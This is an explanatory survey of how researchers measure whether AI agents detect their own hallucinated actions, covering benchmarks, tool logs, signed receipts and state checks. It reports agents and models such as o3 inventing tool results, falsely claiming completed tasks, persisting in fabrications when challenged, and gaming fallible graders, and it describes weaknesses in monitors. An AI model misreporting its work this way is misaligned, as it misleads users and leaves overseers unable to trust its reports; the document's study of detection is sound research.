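# Measuring Whether AI Agents Catch Their Own Hallucinated Actions

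## Agents, hallucinated actions and self-verification

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may search the web, run code, edit files or change records in a company's database, and one task can take hundreds of calls. Like chatbots, agents sometimes reason badly. They also make mistakes that matter more once a model can act, such as using an order number that appears nowhere in their instructions, quoting the output of a program they never ran, or telling the user that a job is finished when nothing has changed. Many agents therefore check their own work before handing it over. We need evidence to know whether those checks catch such mistakes, but it is difficult to get because the model that made the mistake usually also writes the check and reports the result.

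### How a run works

The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. At each step the harness gives the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes either a message or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final report or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The full record of messages, tool calls and tool results is the trajectory. The files, database rows and services that the calls act on make up the environment state, which an evaluator can inspect without asking the agent.

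Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The shop's agent has three tools, which find a customer's orders, issue a refund for a given order number, and look up the status of a refund. It searches for orders under the customer's email address and gets an empty list, because she bought the kettle from a different account. It then calls the refund tool for order 48213, a number that appears neither in her message nor in any tool result. The payment service returns a "no such order" error. The agent makes no more calls. In its next message, it states that a second attempt went through with confirmation code R-7719. In its final report, it tells the customer that $40 is on its way and that it has checked the refund against the payment record.

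That short run contains four separate errors.

| Error | Where it occurs | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an invented identifier | The refund call for order 48213 | The number appears nowhere in the context before the call |
| Reporting the result of a call never made | Confirmation code R-7719 | The trajectory holds one refund call, and it failed |
| Claiming success that the database contradicts | "$40 is on its way" | The refunds table has no entry for this customer |
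| Overstating how much was checked | "Checked against the payment record" | The trajectory holds no status lookup |

A hallucinated action is an action based on something absent from the agent's context, or an action or result that the agent reports but that never occurred. The invented order number and the invented confirmation code are both examples. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related definition, based on unfaithfulness to the agent's instructions, history or observations. A false success is a claim that the task is complete when the environment state shows otherwise. An overclaim is a final report of work that the agent's trajectory shows it did not do.

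The four errors occur together in this example, but they don't have to. If the payment service had accepted a valid refund request, returned "OK", and then dropped the request from its queue overnight, an agent that reported success would have produced a false success without inventing anything. If the refund had gone through and the agent had made up only the status lookup, the customer would have her money and the database would be correct, but the report would still be false. An invented order number could also match a real order, in which case the call would succeed and send $40 to a stranger.

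An honest wrong answer is different from all of these. Suppose the agent finds the right order and reads the shop's policy, but applies the 30-day limit for unwanted goods instead of the longer one for faulty goods. It tells the customer that it has issued no refund because she is four days late. She is owed the money, so the agent has failed, but everything it said about its own actions is true, and a supervisor reading the message could quickly find the mistake. An evaluator who checks only whether the refund was due and paid will give this run and the kettle run the same score.

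*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and record where each failure began. Forty began with a wrong decision on adequate information. Twenty-five began with a fabrication, in which an agent made up a fact or lookup result, claimed a check it had never carried out, or passed a tool a placeholder such as YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY, after which the tool reported success. Fabrication accounted for 26% of the failures overall, but its share varied by system, from 7% in one large group of runs to 39% in another, so 26% is not a general rate. The results do show that fabrication is a common way for a run to go wrong, though less common than bad judgement.

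### What self-verification covers

Self-verification means the checks an agent makes on its own work, which differ widely. The easiest is rereading, in which the model looks for mistakes in its trajectory or draft answer. An agent can instead query the environment, which in the refund case would take one call to the status tool. Coding agents often write and run their own tests. A test's output is new information, but the same model chose what to test, so one misreading of the task can affect both the program and the test.

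When an agent declares the task finished, some harnesses also send it an instruction to check before they accept the result. This determines when the agent checks but lets it decide how. It may look up the refund, or it may reread its own sentence about R-7719 and declare the task finished again.

The trouble with rereading is easiest to see in that second case. The context now includes a sentence stating that the refund went through, in the same fluent prose as the true sentences around it, and nothing further has arrived from the payment service. Whatever the model concludes, it concludes from the same text as before. Information theory has a standard result that covers this. Write *S* for the true state of the refunds table, *T* for the trajectory and *V* for the verdict the model reaches by rereading. The verdict depends on the table only by way of the trajectory, and so

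I(S; V) ≤ I(S; T)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Rereading can extract what the trajectory already holds about the refund and no more. A status lookup brings in a fresh observation *O*, and the information available becomes

I(S; T, O) = I(S; T) + I(S; O | T)

The last term is what the lookup adds. If the lookup is accurate, that term is zero only when the trajectory already determined the answer.

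This is an upper limit and does not measure how close agents come to it. A careful rereading of the kettle run would catch the false refund claim, since the error message is still there and no second refund call follows it. Rereading cannot catch it if the harness has condensed earlier steps to save space, leaving a summary that reads "refund issued, R-7719" and no error message.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%) that Wang and colleagues studied, a message or observation in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent ever mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, as when a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. A careful reader could therefore have stopped many of these failures without new evidence.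 However, a language model assigned the labels, and the researchers have no human agreement figures for them. The sample also excludes any run in which an agent spotted the contradiction and recovered, so the figures don't measure how often rereading fails.

### Early experiments on self-correction

Research on models correcting themselves predates most of today's agents. Three systems appeared between March and May 2023, and they differ mainly in where the feedback comes from.

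*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used no outside feedback. One model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it using those comments, for up to four rounds. This worked very well on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. With GPT-4, the score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, and the score for writing a sentence that includes a long list of required concepts rose from 15 to 45. Mathematics scores barely improved, rising from 92.9% to 93.1% with GPT-4 and not changing with GPT-3.5. This was because ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematical answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five points, which suggests that the models could often correct an error but mostly could not find it.

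*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), gave the model several attempts at a task and had it write notes on each failure for use in the next attempt. Some of the tasks came from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores such as examining a mug under a desk lamp. A common failure in ALFWorld closely resembled the refund case: the agent acted as though it had picked up an object when it hadn't, then took a long series of actions that depended on having it. Shinn and colleagues used a crude rule to detect such runs. If the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions, it had to stop, reflect and start again. With this rule the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. Shinn and colleagues based the rule on what happened in the environment and did not ask the model whether anything was wrong.

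For programming tasks, the Reflexion agent wrote up to six tests of its own and submitted its program once they passed. This raised accuracy from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to tests that passed wrong programs. Among programs that passed the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. They also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 hard problems in the language Rust. The plain model solved 60%, the full method 68%, and reflection without any tests 52%. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four programs, which is too few to rely on. Still, their explanation is plausible: without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was already right, so it kept editing.

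In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model check its answer with a search engine or code interpreter, write a critique that included what the tool returned, and revise the answer. They also ran the procedure without the tool, so that the model supplied its own "evidence". On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT's F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) was 64.3 before checking, 67.3 after checking without search and 74.9 after checking with search. The score of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, went from 58.6 to 58.3 without search and to 64.9 with it.

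Checking with tools did not always improve accuracy. On one set of arithmetic word problems, the older model's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.7% after checking, with or without the interpreter. Gou and colleagues also tested an artificial condition in which the model revised only answers that were in fact wrong. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, ChatGPT then reached 83.9%, compared with 78.2% when it revised everything. Much of that gap presumably consists of right answers that an unneeded revision made wrong. A check that reports errors in correct work does harm, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the net gain.

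The next papers were sceptical of self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, where the model gets no external feedback. On reasoning tasks, models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested GPT-4 on an arithmetic puzzle, on colouring graphs so that no neighbours match, and on formal planning problems. Performance collapsed when GPT-4 criticised its own answers, and rose substantially when a program guaranteed to judge correctly checked them. Simply asking GPT-4 again after each rejection kept most of the benefit, so the wording of the criticism added little beyond the correct verdict.

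### Why puzzles do not settle the matter

The pessimistic 2023 results are weak evidence that agents cannot check their own actions, because they come from puzzles. Everything relevant to a puzzle is in the prompt, so a model that has made a bad inference can check it only by making more inferences. Long tasks need this kind of checking least, since an agent can often use tools to look up what happened. For example, an agent with a status tool can check in one step whether a refund went through. Later models also practise checking during training. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) through which the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, and it lists web browsing and Python among the tools they use while reasoning.

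Other features of long tasks make errors harder to catch. A false belief may spread into plans, summaries and messages to other agents before any symptom is visible. In the larger of the two collections that Wang and colleagues studied, the median failure began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Most of those runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps; among the longer runs, all from Magentic-One, it was 18 steps. An agent also has to decide whether to check and what to check, whereas in the puzzle experiments the researchers decided this for the model. Puzzles are simple to score because they have known answers, but a model that solves a graph colouring has no occasion to claim that it called a payment service, so its score doesn't show whether it would give a true account of its work.

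### The o3 investigation

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, documented that last gap in April 2025 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They had early access to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, and tested it in conversations with no code tool available. The model repeatedly claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 gave one that was not prime, along with an account of the tests it had supposedly run. When challenged, it maintained that it had run the tests and blamed a mistake in copying out the result. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a computation on a laptop outside the chat.

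In these cases the model clearly reported the result of a call it never made, since it had no tool to call. Asking the model about its report revealed little, because each follow-up question drew a more detailed fabrication. Chowdhury and colleagues offered several hypotheses, two of which bear on checking. One is that training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no reason to describe its method truthfully. The other is that the model's private reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its context, so it could not consult that reasoning when asked how it had reached an answer. The setup put o3 at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the model was built to use Python as it reasons and had no access to it here. But tools also fail in ordinary use, so a model can face a similar situation outside a test.

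OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) cites the Transluce investigation and acknowledges that o3 would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken or report unfinished tasks as complete. OpenAI explains that some deceptive text may carry over from pretraining data, and that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, because an attempt that looks successful earns a high reward. This explanation fits the Transluce cases reasonably well, but OpenAI did not trace any particular conversation to a cause. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* lists pretending to have completed a task among the most common failures of deployed models.

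To remedy this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it could not. In these tasks, tools were disabled or returned error codes, images were missing, or some obstacle blocked a coding job. When OpenAI then tested the models with broken browsing tools, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning version 11%; on blocked coding tasks, the rates were 47% and 17%. These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training. OpenAI was still testing for these behaviours on GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026.

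The figures have a more basic limit as evidence of self-verification. OpenAI counted false responses, and a model could give fewer of them either by inventing less or by inventing just as much and catching more of it before answering.

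## Establishing what the agent really did

To tell those two possibilities apart, an evaluator has to know what happened in each run without relying on the agent's account. The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest, and applies them to the kettle run, in which the agent invented an order number, a confirmation code, a refund and a check of the payment record.

| Evidence | What it reveals in the kettle run | What it can miss |
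|---|---|---|
| The agent's own words | Nothing | All four inventions |
| A reference text | Nothing, since the false report reads like a correct one | Any false report that contains the expected words |
| An LLM judge | Up to all four, if it can read the tool calls | Whatever it overlooks or has no evidence about |
| The tool log | All four | A tool that returns "OK" and does nothing |
| The environment state | The missing refund | An invented status lookup when the refund is correct |
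| Recomputation of the correct result | That the refund belonged to a different order | False claims about how the agent worked |

The order is only rough because the last three show different things. The tool log shows what the agent did, the state shows what it changed, and recomputation shows what it should have done or reported.

### Evidence from text

The agent's report is weak evidence of what it did because the evaluation is testing that report. Asking the agent to confirm the report adds little, as Transluce found with o3.

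Many benchmarks compare the final answer with a stored reference text, which can work if the reference contains the right answer. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined a benchmark whose references lacked the right answers. The agents used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools, and the references were phrases such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" and "Event deleted". None of the 356 references in the test sample contained a value missing from the question.

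Earlier versions of the study used a word-matching rule as one of their scoring methods. An answer passed if it contained the reference answer's opening characters near the start or any of the reference's first few longer words. An agent could therefore pass by naming Mumbai and making up the temperature. Under this rule, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% on 306 runs. Gurram then checked the same runs against the tool calls and the correct values, and the score fell to 5.6%. The model had executed no tool in 94% of the runs.

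An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's run, can recognize paraphrases, but it has the same problem if it reads only the answer and the reference. Gurram compared judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 runs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Rewording the prompt could change a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. The person who wrote the best prompt had already looked at the sample, so even 0.72 is probably too high.

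The human labels were also an unreliable standard. The three people agreed closely with one another, but they had read the same uninformative references as the judges. Gurram's checking program could score 85 of the runs, and it disagreed with the human majority on 18 of them. One person compared those 18 with the correct tool outputs, which supported the program in 16 cases and the humans in none, with two ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. Although only one person made the comparison, the 16 to 0 split is strong evidence that the program had better information than the human labelers.

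Judges have more evidence when they read the whole trajectory, but they still miss many false successes. They can also be unstable. When Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the evaluation of one setup on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark with an LLM judge, its overall score changed by 18.9 percentage points (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026).

### The tool log and signed receipts

The harness writes the tool log, the part of the trajectory that holds the calls and their results. A model that falsely reports a second refund call therefore cannot add that call to the log. An intact log is usually all the evaluator needs to identify an invented tool result.

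Someone who does not run the harness may have no reason to trust that the log is intact. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, addresses this with signed receipts. After each tool call, the harness records the tool's name, the time, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. The harness then computes a signature from these items and a secret key:

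signature = HMAC-SHA256(key; receipt number, tool name, input hash, output hash, time)

The model never has the key, so it cannot produce a valid signature for a call that did not happen. In the kettle run, the first refund call would have a receipt showing an error, and the supposed second call would have no receipt.

A valid receipt proves that the holder of the key recorded a particular tool call with a particular input and output, but not that the output was true. If the payment service returns "OK" and later drops the refund, the receipt is still valid even though the customer has not been refunded. Basu writes that receipts also cannot rule out faulty reasoning from correct data or subtly misleading paraphrase. A smaller gap in the design is that the paper's signature formula omits the count of results and the key facts stored in each receipt, although Basu writes that changing the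 count would invalidate the signature. A checker would have to derive both again from an output that matches the signed hash.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 synthetic responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones. It detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of misstated counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. Looking up a receipt is exact, so the system presumably missed errors because it misidentified which receipt a sentence referred to.

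Later work suggests that this matching is the harder part. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, moves the signing into a separate process, where compromised agent code cannot easily reach the key. Its receipts also distinguish a call rejected before it ran from one that ran and failed, and neither can support a claim of success. On 60 live runs, the system caught 25 of the 26 replies that the receipts did not support, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 that they did support. The errors came from the program that decided what each reply claimed, not from the cryptography. Maxwell adds that the receipts cover every action only if the agent has no other way to act, so the guarantee does not extend to an agent with direct command-line access.

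### When the logged call is not the call that ran

The log normally holds the call as the agent sent it. The call may then pass through several layers of software between the harness and the program that carries it out, and any of them can change the text. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which means something different. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by replaying 47,828 command-line calls from developers' real sessions on Windows with a substitute program that reported what it received and executed nothing.

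Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. The problem is largely limited to Windows. On Linux, commands that a harness passed straight to the Bash shell arrived unchanged, but some harnesses that typed or rewrote commands first altered them.

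Yang and colleagues also gave 102 failed calls to an LLM judge that read the trajectory, and it attributed 97 of the failures to the model. According to human labels, corrected in places using evidence from execution, the software between the model and the program caused 56 failures. The judge could hardly have detected this, because the trajectory did not contain the altered text.

An agent can make a false claim without having invented anything. In one test, 13 models each tried three times to save a change to a code repository with a message that contained quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the intended message reached the repository intact in only one of the 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent wrongly claimed completion. On a larger set of tasks designed to trigger such alterations, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as complete. Those are false successes, but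 an evaluator who counted them all as hallucinations would blame many agents for believing their tools' output. Whether an agent should have checked the repository before reporting is a fair but separate question.

### Inspecting the environment state

Checking the repository would have immediately shown that the message was wrong. ThinkingBox, a test system from Microsoft and several universities, applies the same idea to office work. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent collects the booking reference, finds the reservation and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty.

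Each ThinkingBox run starts from a fresh copy of known records, and the agent can change them only through the tools for that task. A second language model plays the customer and supplies details when the agent asks. When the conversation ends, the system compares the final database with the one a correct run should leave, and it fails the run if it finds wrong values, missing changes or changes nobody asked for. Tool calls can come in any order, so an agent can look up the support ticket before the booking, or repeat a failed search, and still pass. In a few tasks, an LLM judge also answers a narrow question, such as whether the agent told the guest that the hotel could not guarantee the room.

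Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on 507 of these tasks, 20 times per task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, at 66.5% of runs. It passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts and 106 on none. Its results on the other 160 varied between attempts, so a single run would not have reliably shown how the model performs on them.

They then asked how the failures would have looked to an evaluator without access to the database, using 79,853 failed runs from 12 of the models:

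| Signs of completion in the failed run | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The run ended cleanly | 84.9% |
| It also included a call to a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

Someone checking the tool log fairly carefully would therefore have missed two thirds of the failures. The most common database error was a wrong value in a record, which occurred in 77.6% of failed runs. In 43.3%, the database contained a change that the task did not call for, and in 25.4% it lacked a required change.

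None of these figures is a rate of false success. Li and colleagues counted a run as ending cleanly if its final message contained the completion marker and no question. An agent that honestly refused a request it should have granted would meet that test, so finding the false claims would also require reading the messages.

Their breakdown of failure types suggests that self-verification could catch some failures. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of failed runs contained a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. Most failed runs had no error in the last tool response, so these problems must often have appeared earlier, where the agent could have found them by rereading its trajectory. However, the classification rule tested for this category first, so the 79.9% includes runs that also had other problems.

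State checks can also miss false claims in an agent's final message. ThinkingBox doesn't score the content of that message for 477 of its 507 tasks, so an agent that issues the right refund but invents the status lookup gets full marks. Li and colleagues accept this to avoid adding the inconsistency of LLM judges to every score. That is reasonable for measuring whether work gets done, but it means the pass rate can't be used as a measure of honesty.

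The expected state can also be wrong. Bhat and colleagues found that experts who reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks disagreed with the automatic evaluation in 92 cases (18.5%). Where the evaluator was a fixed program, the causes included annotation errors and overly strict matching of the final state. ThinkingBox reduces this risk by leaving out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, which makes it somewhat less realistic.

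### Recomputing the correct result

Some tasks don't change the environment. If a user asks for tomorrow's temperature, the database is the same whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Gurram could still check such answers by running the correct call afterwards to get the value the agent should have reported. This works because the simulated tools, apart from a shared calendar, always return the same output for the same input. To test this, Gurram replayed 10,396 stored tool results and reproduced every one, apart from the dates on which forecasts had run.

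The checking program, which Gurram calls a validator, uses no language model. It works out from the user's question which calls the task requires, and then applies four tests:

- **Tools (T):** The agent executed every required call, in the right order where order matters.
- **Parameters (P):** The values that the tools actually ran with match the request.
- **State (S):** The successful changes to records are exactly the required ones. This applies only to tasks that change something.
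- **Answer (A):** The final answer contains every required value, and the correct tool output, or the question itself, supports each value of a kind the program can recognise, such as a price, date or identifier.

A run is correct only if it passes all the tests that apply (T ∧ P ∧ S ∧ A). Otherwise, the validator assigns the first outcome code that fits. The first code is "fabricated", which applies when the agent reports values or a successful change without executing any call, or claims a change that never succeeded. The remaining codes, in order, are "schema error" (every call was malformed and the agent asserted nothing), "refused", "incomplete" (T failed), "wrong parameters" (P failed), "wrong state" (S failed) and "wrong answer values" (A failed).

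This order helps separate false statements from wrong solutions. The kettle run would count as fabricated, while the agent that honestly misapplied the 30-day limit would probably count as refused. But it doesn't catch every false statement. If the refund had gone through and the agent had invented only the status lookup, the run would pass all four tests, because the task did not require a lookup and "I checked the payment record" contains no value to compare. To catch such claims, an evaluator still has to check the report against the log.

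Recomputation also depends on knowing what the task required. The benchmark came with a stored list of correct calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 tasks (38%) that list contradicted the question the agent had received, so Gurram derived the requirements from the questions instead. Average accuracy was 46.8% with the derived requirements and 27.5% with the stored ones, while changing any one of 20 smaller rules in the validator moved accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Gurram developed those rules while looking at parts of the same data, so a test on new tasks would be more convincing.

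### How the choice of evidence changes the result

Gurram re-scored 33,583 runs from 13 models, including runs from an experiment in which the harness intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one value with another that was valid but wrong, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received the result for Manchester and carried on. Because the harness made the change after the model had written the call, the agent could catch the error only by noticing something wrong in the result.

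Each altered run had a partner, in which the same model did the same task without interference. The effect of the alteration is the difference between the two error rates. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the altered run was wrong, and *c* the number in which only the clean run was wrong, then for *n* pairs

change in error rate = (b − c) / n = (286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

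The 95% confidence interval ran from 18.4 to 25.5 points. Among the 376 pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and all its calls were valid, the error rate rose much further, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Other ways of scoring the same runs gave very different results.

| Scoring method | Accuracy of Gemini-2.0-Flash | Change in error rate, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 63.4% | −3.2 points |
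| Majority of three LLM judges | 29.4% | +2.5 points |
| Validator | 5.6% | +22.0 points |

Word matching gave the wrong sign because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference. The judges had already marked 67.2% of the clean runs wrong, so there were few right answers for the alteration to change. Of the 286 runs that turned from right to wrong, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. An evaluator who had only the judges' figures might have concluded instead that agents were noticing the bad value and recovering.

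The validator's own figures also need careful interpretation. The alteration raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate by only 0.6 points, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the model had executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, leaving no call to corrupt.

### Fabrication that the harness helps to cause

Across the 13 models, the share of runs in which the agent reported a tool result without executing any call ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini-2.0-Flash reached 38.5%. These figures are lower bounds because Gurram identified fabrications with a fixed rule, which did not flag about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged. No human labels are available yet to show whether the rule or the judge was right.

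Much of this came from the way the harness parsed the model's text. The prompt asked the model to write an action, wait for the result, and later write a final answer, but nothing made it stop after the action. A model could write a call to the weather tool and go straight on to a final answer that included a temperature. The harness checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run without executing the call, and the user received a temperature that the model had written without any weather data. Of the 469 runs by proprietary models that contained no executed call, 462 followed this pattern.

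The model invented the temperature, but the harness contributed by removing the model's chance to see a real result. The same model can behave quite differently in another setup. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% with native function calling, an interface in which the model issues tool calls in a dedicated format. Gurram suggests that much of the fabrication would be prevented by this interface, a forced stop after each action, or a rule against final answers that follow an unexecuted action. Other gaps in harness design are also common. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) audited nine production agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

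A small pilot gives little support for the idea that models fabricate results more often because their tools are simulated. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated and real tools, and fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a rate 8.8 points lower when the tools were real.

The models in the study date mostly from 2023 to early 2025, so its fabrication rates are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison of scoring methods is less dated because the different methods scored the same runs, and a reference such as "Event deleted" would be no more informative with a newer model.

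### A monitor that seemed to work

The study also shows how weak evidence can make a check look better than it is. Gurram built a monitor that watched each run and withheld the answer if the agent had made two tool errors or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld about a third of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer, as measured by word matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered that share to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often.

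The validator removed the monitor's small remaining advantage. On the 475 tasks the validator could score, the monitor withheld 186 answers. In a parallel set of runs without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 130 wrong ones. Identical runs of this model often differ, so the monitor may not be worse than chance, but these results don't suggest that it could pick out wrong answers. It reacted to tool errors about as often in altered runs as in clean ones (3.2% against 3.5%), because a call for the wrong city executes normally. It also couldn't detect results invented without a tool call, because it had no tool output to compare them with.

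## Choosing the errors the agent has to catch

Gurram's monitor could not detect valid requests for the wrong city, but it might have looked quite good in a test full of timeouts. The choice of errors in a test therefore strongly affects what we can learn from it about self-verification.

Evaluators can get errors in four main ways. They can label mistakes that agents make naturally, freeze a real run at a risky moment, plant a mistake in a written dialogue, or make a working tool malfunction during a run.

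| Source | Realism | Control | Cost | Certainty about the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors, labelled afterwards | High | Low, since evaluators get whatever errors occur | High, since people must read each run | High for the outcome, lower for where it went wrong |
| Frozen moments | Fairly high, but the history often comes from another model | High, since every model faces the same moment | High to build, low to reuse | Depends on a judge, unless the evaluator restores the environment too |
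| Errors planted in a dialogue | Fairly low | High | Low | High |
| Faults injected into live tools | Medium, since the agent acts freely but the fault is artificial | High over the fault, low over what follows | Medium | High for the fault, lower for whether the agent noticed |

### What makes a task realistic

In a realistic task, the agent's actions have lasting effects. A model that gets a puzzle wrong can write a new answer, but a $40 refund to a stranger remains until someone reverses it, and the trajectory may show no sign of the error. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used a benchmark in which an agent looks up values with tools and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 runs finished. In 393 of those (37%), the grid held a wrong value that the tool's receipt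 had confirmed as set. The receipts were accurate, but they confirmed only that the tool had stored what the agent sent, not that the value was correct.

The task should also have many steps that depend on one another, so that an early error has time to spread. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) compared errors from the previous round of tool calls with errors that had spread or accumulated over several rounds. GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 for diagnosing the recent errors and 53.7 for the older ones. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 78.9 to 76.4. Both models still completed more than 91% of the tasks with either kind of error, so an evaluator who looked only at completion would have missed how often their diagnosis was poor. However, the benchmark requires a written reflection in every round, so it can't show whether an agent would have checked for errors without being told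 to.

Tests often hint that the agent should look for a mistake, since even asking whether a run contains one does this. A realistic test leaves out the hint, because agents don't get it in ordinary use. It also includes runs with no error, since otherwise an agent that always reports a problem would get a perfect score.

Finally, the agent should have made the errors itself, because it can look at someone else's mistakes afresh. This requirement is the hardest to combine with good experimental control, and most of the benchmarks below do not meet it.

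### Errors that occurred naturally

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps each. The tasks covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use. The researchers classed 443 trajectories as hallucinated and 250 as not.

The benchmark counts a run as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the correct one, which is much broader than a hallucinated action. This includes an arithmetic slip that makes the answer wrong, but leaves out an invented status lookup if the refund went through. The benchmark therefore does not separate wrong solutions from false statements about what the agent did, and its results apply mainly to wrong solutions.

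The main task is to find the step responsible for the wrong answer. Write y(τ) for the final answer of trajectory τ, y* for the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the run that would follow if someone corrected step t and the agent carried on from there. For a run with a wrong answer, the responsible step is

t* = min { t : y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

In other words, it is the earliest step whose correction would have produced the right answer. In the kettle run, this would probably be the refund call with the invented order number, since the agent could have asked the customer for the number instead. The invented confirmation code came later, so it would get no label.

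Ten annotators applied the definition by tracing errors back through each run, using draft explanations from language models. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination and 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. The second figure is respectable for such a difficult judgement, but it means some of the step labels are debatable.

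Liu and colleagues sorted the errors into five categories and 14 subcategories. They then gave the finished trajectories to 13 models and asked each to find the responsible step.

| Category | Runs | Random guess | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude-4.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | 9.6% | 31.3% | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | 82 | 8.8% | 26.8% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Reasoning | 118 | 10.3% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% |
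| Human interaction | 73 | 7.4% | 39.7% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| Tool use | 103 | 7.2% | 4.9% | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| All | 443 | 8.7% | 32.7% | 41.1% | 33.4% |

Tool use was by far the hardest category. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, and GPT-5 did worse than a random guess. The category covers missing calls, wrong arguments, unnecessary calls and conflicts between parallel calls. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble working out the state of the environment from a series of calls and results. A missing call is also hard to spot because there is no faulty text to find.

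The scores are low partly because of how Liu and colleagues chose the runs. They gave each candidate run to four models and dropped it if all four agreed on the verdict and the responsible step. This removed the easy cases, so the same models would probably do better on an ordinary sample. All four were among the 13 models in the final test, which may have disadvantaged them relative to the other nine.

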